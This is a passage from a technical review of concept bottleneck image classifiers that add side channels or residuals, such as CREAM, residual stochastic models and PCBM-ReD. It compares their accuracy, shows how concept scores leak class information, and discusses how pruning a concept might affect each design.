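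**(1 − p) × loss with the side channel + p × loss without it**

The second term trains the model to predict from the concepts alone. Unlike SIS regularisation, neither term penalises the side channel for changing a prediction.

Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, with two concept lists. The shorter list can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover because both are just "tops". The longer one adds three concepts for the season. They also tested CREAM on the bird dataset and on recognising smiles in CelebA. The first column of results gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives the true concepts.

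| Dataset | True concepts | CREAM without side channel | CREAM | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Birds | 100% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Smiling | 84.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 78.5% |

With 8 concepts, the side channel adds 35 points of accuracy. If the full model's bottleneck mode is about as accurate as the version trained without a side channel, the side channel must change at least 35 percent of the answers. Raising *p* almost to 1 barely changed this, since accuracy stayed close to the black box's. So dropping the side channel during training doesn't stop a model from relying on it later when the concepts are insufficient. Debot and Marra found something similar on CelebA, where random dropping raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy, and by less than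 their own penalty did.

The permitted connections had a more striking effect. An ordinary concept bottleneck with the same 8 concepts and no side channel reached 91.2 percent accuracy, although the true concepts support only 60 percent, so its concept scores leaked information about the class. Adding a side channel barely changed its accuracy (91.0 percent), because the leak already supplied the information the concepts lacked. CREAM's connections closed the leak, so its accuracy without a side channel showed how incomplete the concept list was. A PCBM has no such restrictions, so its accuracy may similarly overstate how well its named concepts can predict the class.

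Kalampalikis and colleagues measure a model's reliance on concepts with a score called concept channel importance (CCI). They credit the concepts and the side channel each with the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. CCI is the concepts' share of the total credit. They recommend choosing *p* so that CCI exceeds 0.5, and found that corrections raised accuracy more in models with higher CCI.

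A CCI of 0.5 is a weak requirement because CCI can rise when the side channel becomes worse at predicting alone, even if the full model relies on it just as much. In an invented example that uses accuracy in place of the loss, guessing gives 10 percent, the concepts alone 57 percent, and both channels together 92 percent. If the side channel alone gives 60 percent, the concepts are credited with (47 + 32) / 2 = 39.5 of the 82 points above guessing, for a CCI of 0.48. If the side channel alone gives 30 percent, they are credited with (47 + 62) / 2 = 54.5 points, and CCI rises to 0.66. Only the second model meets the requirement, but in both models the side channel adds 35 points to what the concepts achieve alone.

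Because the side channel has one output per class, a designer can use it as a hint about which classes need more concepts, though not about what those concepts are. The output was nearly constant across images for trousers and dresses, which the 8 concepts identify, but varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots.

### Modelling concepts and residual together

For each image, a residual stochastic model predicts a mean for every concept and residual variable, and the covariances between these variables. It then samples a 0 or 1 for each variable and passes the results to a linear classifier.

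The residual raises accuracy substantially when the concept list is short. With only 9 of 85 animal attributes, accuracy rose from 68.4 percent for a stochastic model without a residual to 91.8 percent with 20 residual variables, close to the black box's 92.5 percent. With 22 of 112 bird concepts, it rose from 49.0 to 68.2 percent, above the black box's 64.8 percent. The extra loss that keeps corrections effective did not lower accuracy on the birds, where accuracy before any corrections was 64.4 percent without it.

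The covariances show which residual variables move with which concepts, and the researchers suggest that comparing them across images could help people infer what a variable stands for. A variable that rises with "stripes" and "plains" might encode zebras, or dry grass in the background, and the covariance doesn't show which. The number of covariances also grows quickly as residual variables are added. With 22 concepts and 20 residual variables, the model predicts 903 separate variances and covariances for each image, and with 500 residual variables it predicts more than 136,000.

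### Decomposing the embedding instead

PCBM-ReD tries to leave nothing for a residual predictor to add. It works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. This small network learns a set of directions and describes each embedding by the few that matter most.
2. For each direction, have a vision-language model describe the images that score highest on it. A second language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them from 1 to 10, and the method keeps those above 6.
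3. Pick concepts one at a time, always taking the one that most reduces the error in rebuilding the embeddings, and skip any that earlier picks already determine.
4. Write each embedding as a weighted sum of the chosen concepts' text embeddings plus a remainder, discard the remainder, and fit a linear classifier to the rest.

The weights in step 4 are the concept scores. Unlike a PCBM's projections, they account for the overlap between concept vectors. With the earlier vectors for "red" (1, 0) and "flower" (0.6, 0.8), an image at (2, 0) had a projection score of 1.2 for "flower", whereas decomposition gives it 0 for "flower" and 2 for "red". But decomposition can also produce odd scores. An image at (1, 2) gets 2.5 for "flower" and −0.5 for "red", even though its projection onto "red" is 1.

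PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 percent on the same 11 datasets, against 87.38 percent for the linear probe, and slightly beat the probe on ImageNet and the bird dataset. It matched PCBM-h on CIFAR-100 in the table above without using a residual predictor. It also keeps CLIP's ability to classify without training examples, and both models score 69.7 percent in that setting.

The decomposition is much less sparse than its name suggests. The researchers searched from 650 upwards for the number of concepts that may have nonzero scores in an image. The larger CLIP model's embeddings have 768 entries, so 650 independent concepts cover 85 percent of its dimensions, and 768 would rebuild every embedding exactly. Random directions could do the same, so exact reconstruction would not show that the concept names are right. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts and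 was reasonable with 50. A shorter list may therefore be possible, but it would leave a larger remainder unless the chosen concepts cover what the embeddings contain.

In a survey, 39 volunteers rated how visible the concepts were, how well they described the image, and whether they plausibly led to the predicted class. PCBM-ReD was rated higher than an earlier method that has a language model describe the classes without access to images, except on food. The volunteers saw only correctly classified images and the top few concepts for each, so their ratings don't cover the hundreds of other concepts that contribute to the class score. The top concepts can also be odd. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, the first was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

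### Frozen backbones and untested edits

Most of these designs can run on a frozen backbone. HybridCBM and PCBM-ReD use frozen CLIP encoders, and Res-CBM extends an existing concept bank. Debot and Marra used precomputed ResNet18 embeddings for the faces but trained the network for handwritten digits jointly with the rest of the model. The residual stochastic model used frozen embeddings for the animals. CREAM freezes its backbone only after adapting it to the task.

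HybridCBM, CREAM, the residual stochastic model and the models with SIS regularisation all train the extra path while the weights on the concepts can still change, which can happen even when the backbone is frozen. Removing the path afterwards would therefore not restore an earlier model, whereas in PCBM-h it does. The SIS penalty would be easy to add to PCBM-h's second stage, because the concept part could stay fixed and the penalty would apply only to what the residual predictor adds.

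Without experiments on global edits, we can only predict what pruning does. In the two-feature problem, a penalty with β = 1 halves the weight that pruning leaves on f₁, from −0.5 to −0.25. HybridCBM uses a loss to separate learned vectors from static concepts, which should help make edits clean. If every learned vector were perpendicular to "dog", none would respond to a change along that direction. But the loss only lowers the average overlap, and other static concepts may still partly overlap with "dog". Someone who prunes "dog" would have to look for learned vectors with names such as "puppy" and trust that the names are complete.

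CREAM's graph sets some concept weights to zero before training, which resembles pruning. The graph doesn't restrict what the side channel learns about those concepts, so CREAM has the same weakness as pruning a PCBM before fitting the residual predictor. PCBM-ReD has no second predictor to preserve the cue, but its decomposition may spread information about a dog over hundreds of scores, so removing one score could leave most of the dog's effect in place. The MetaShift scenarios could test all of these designs.
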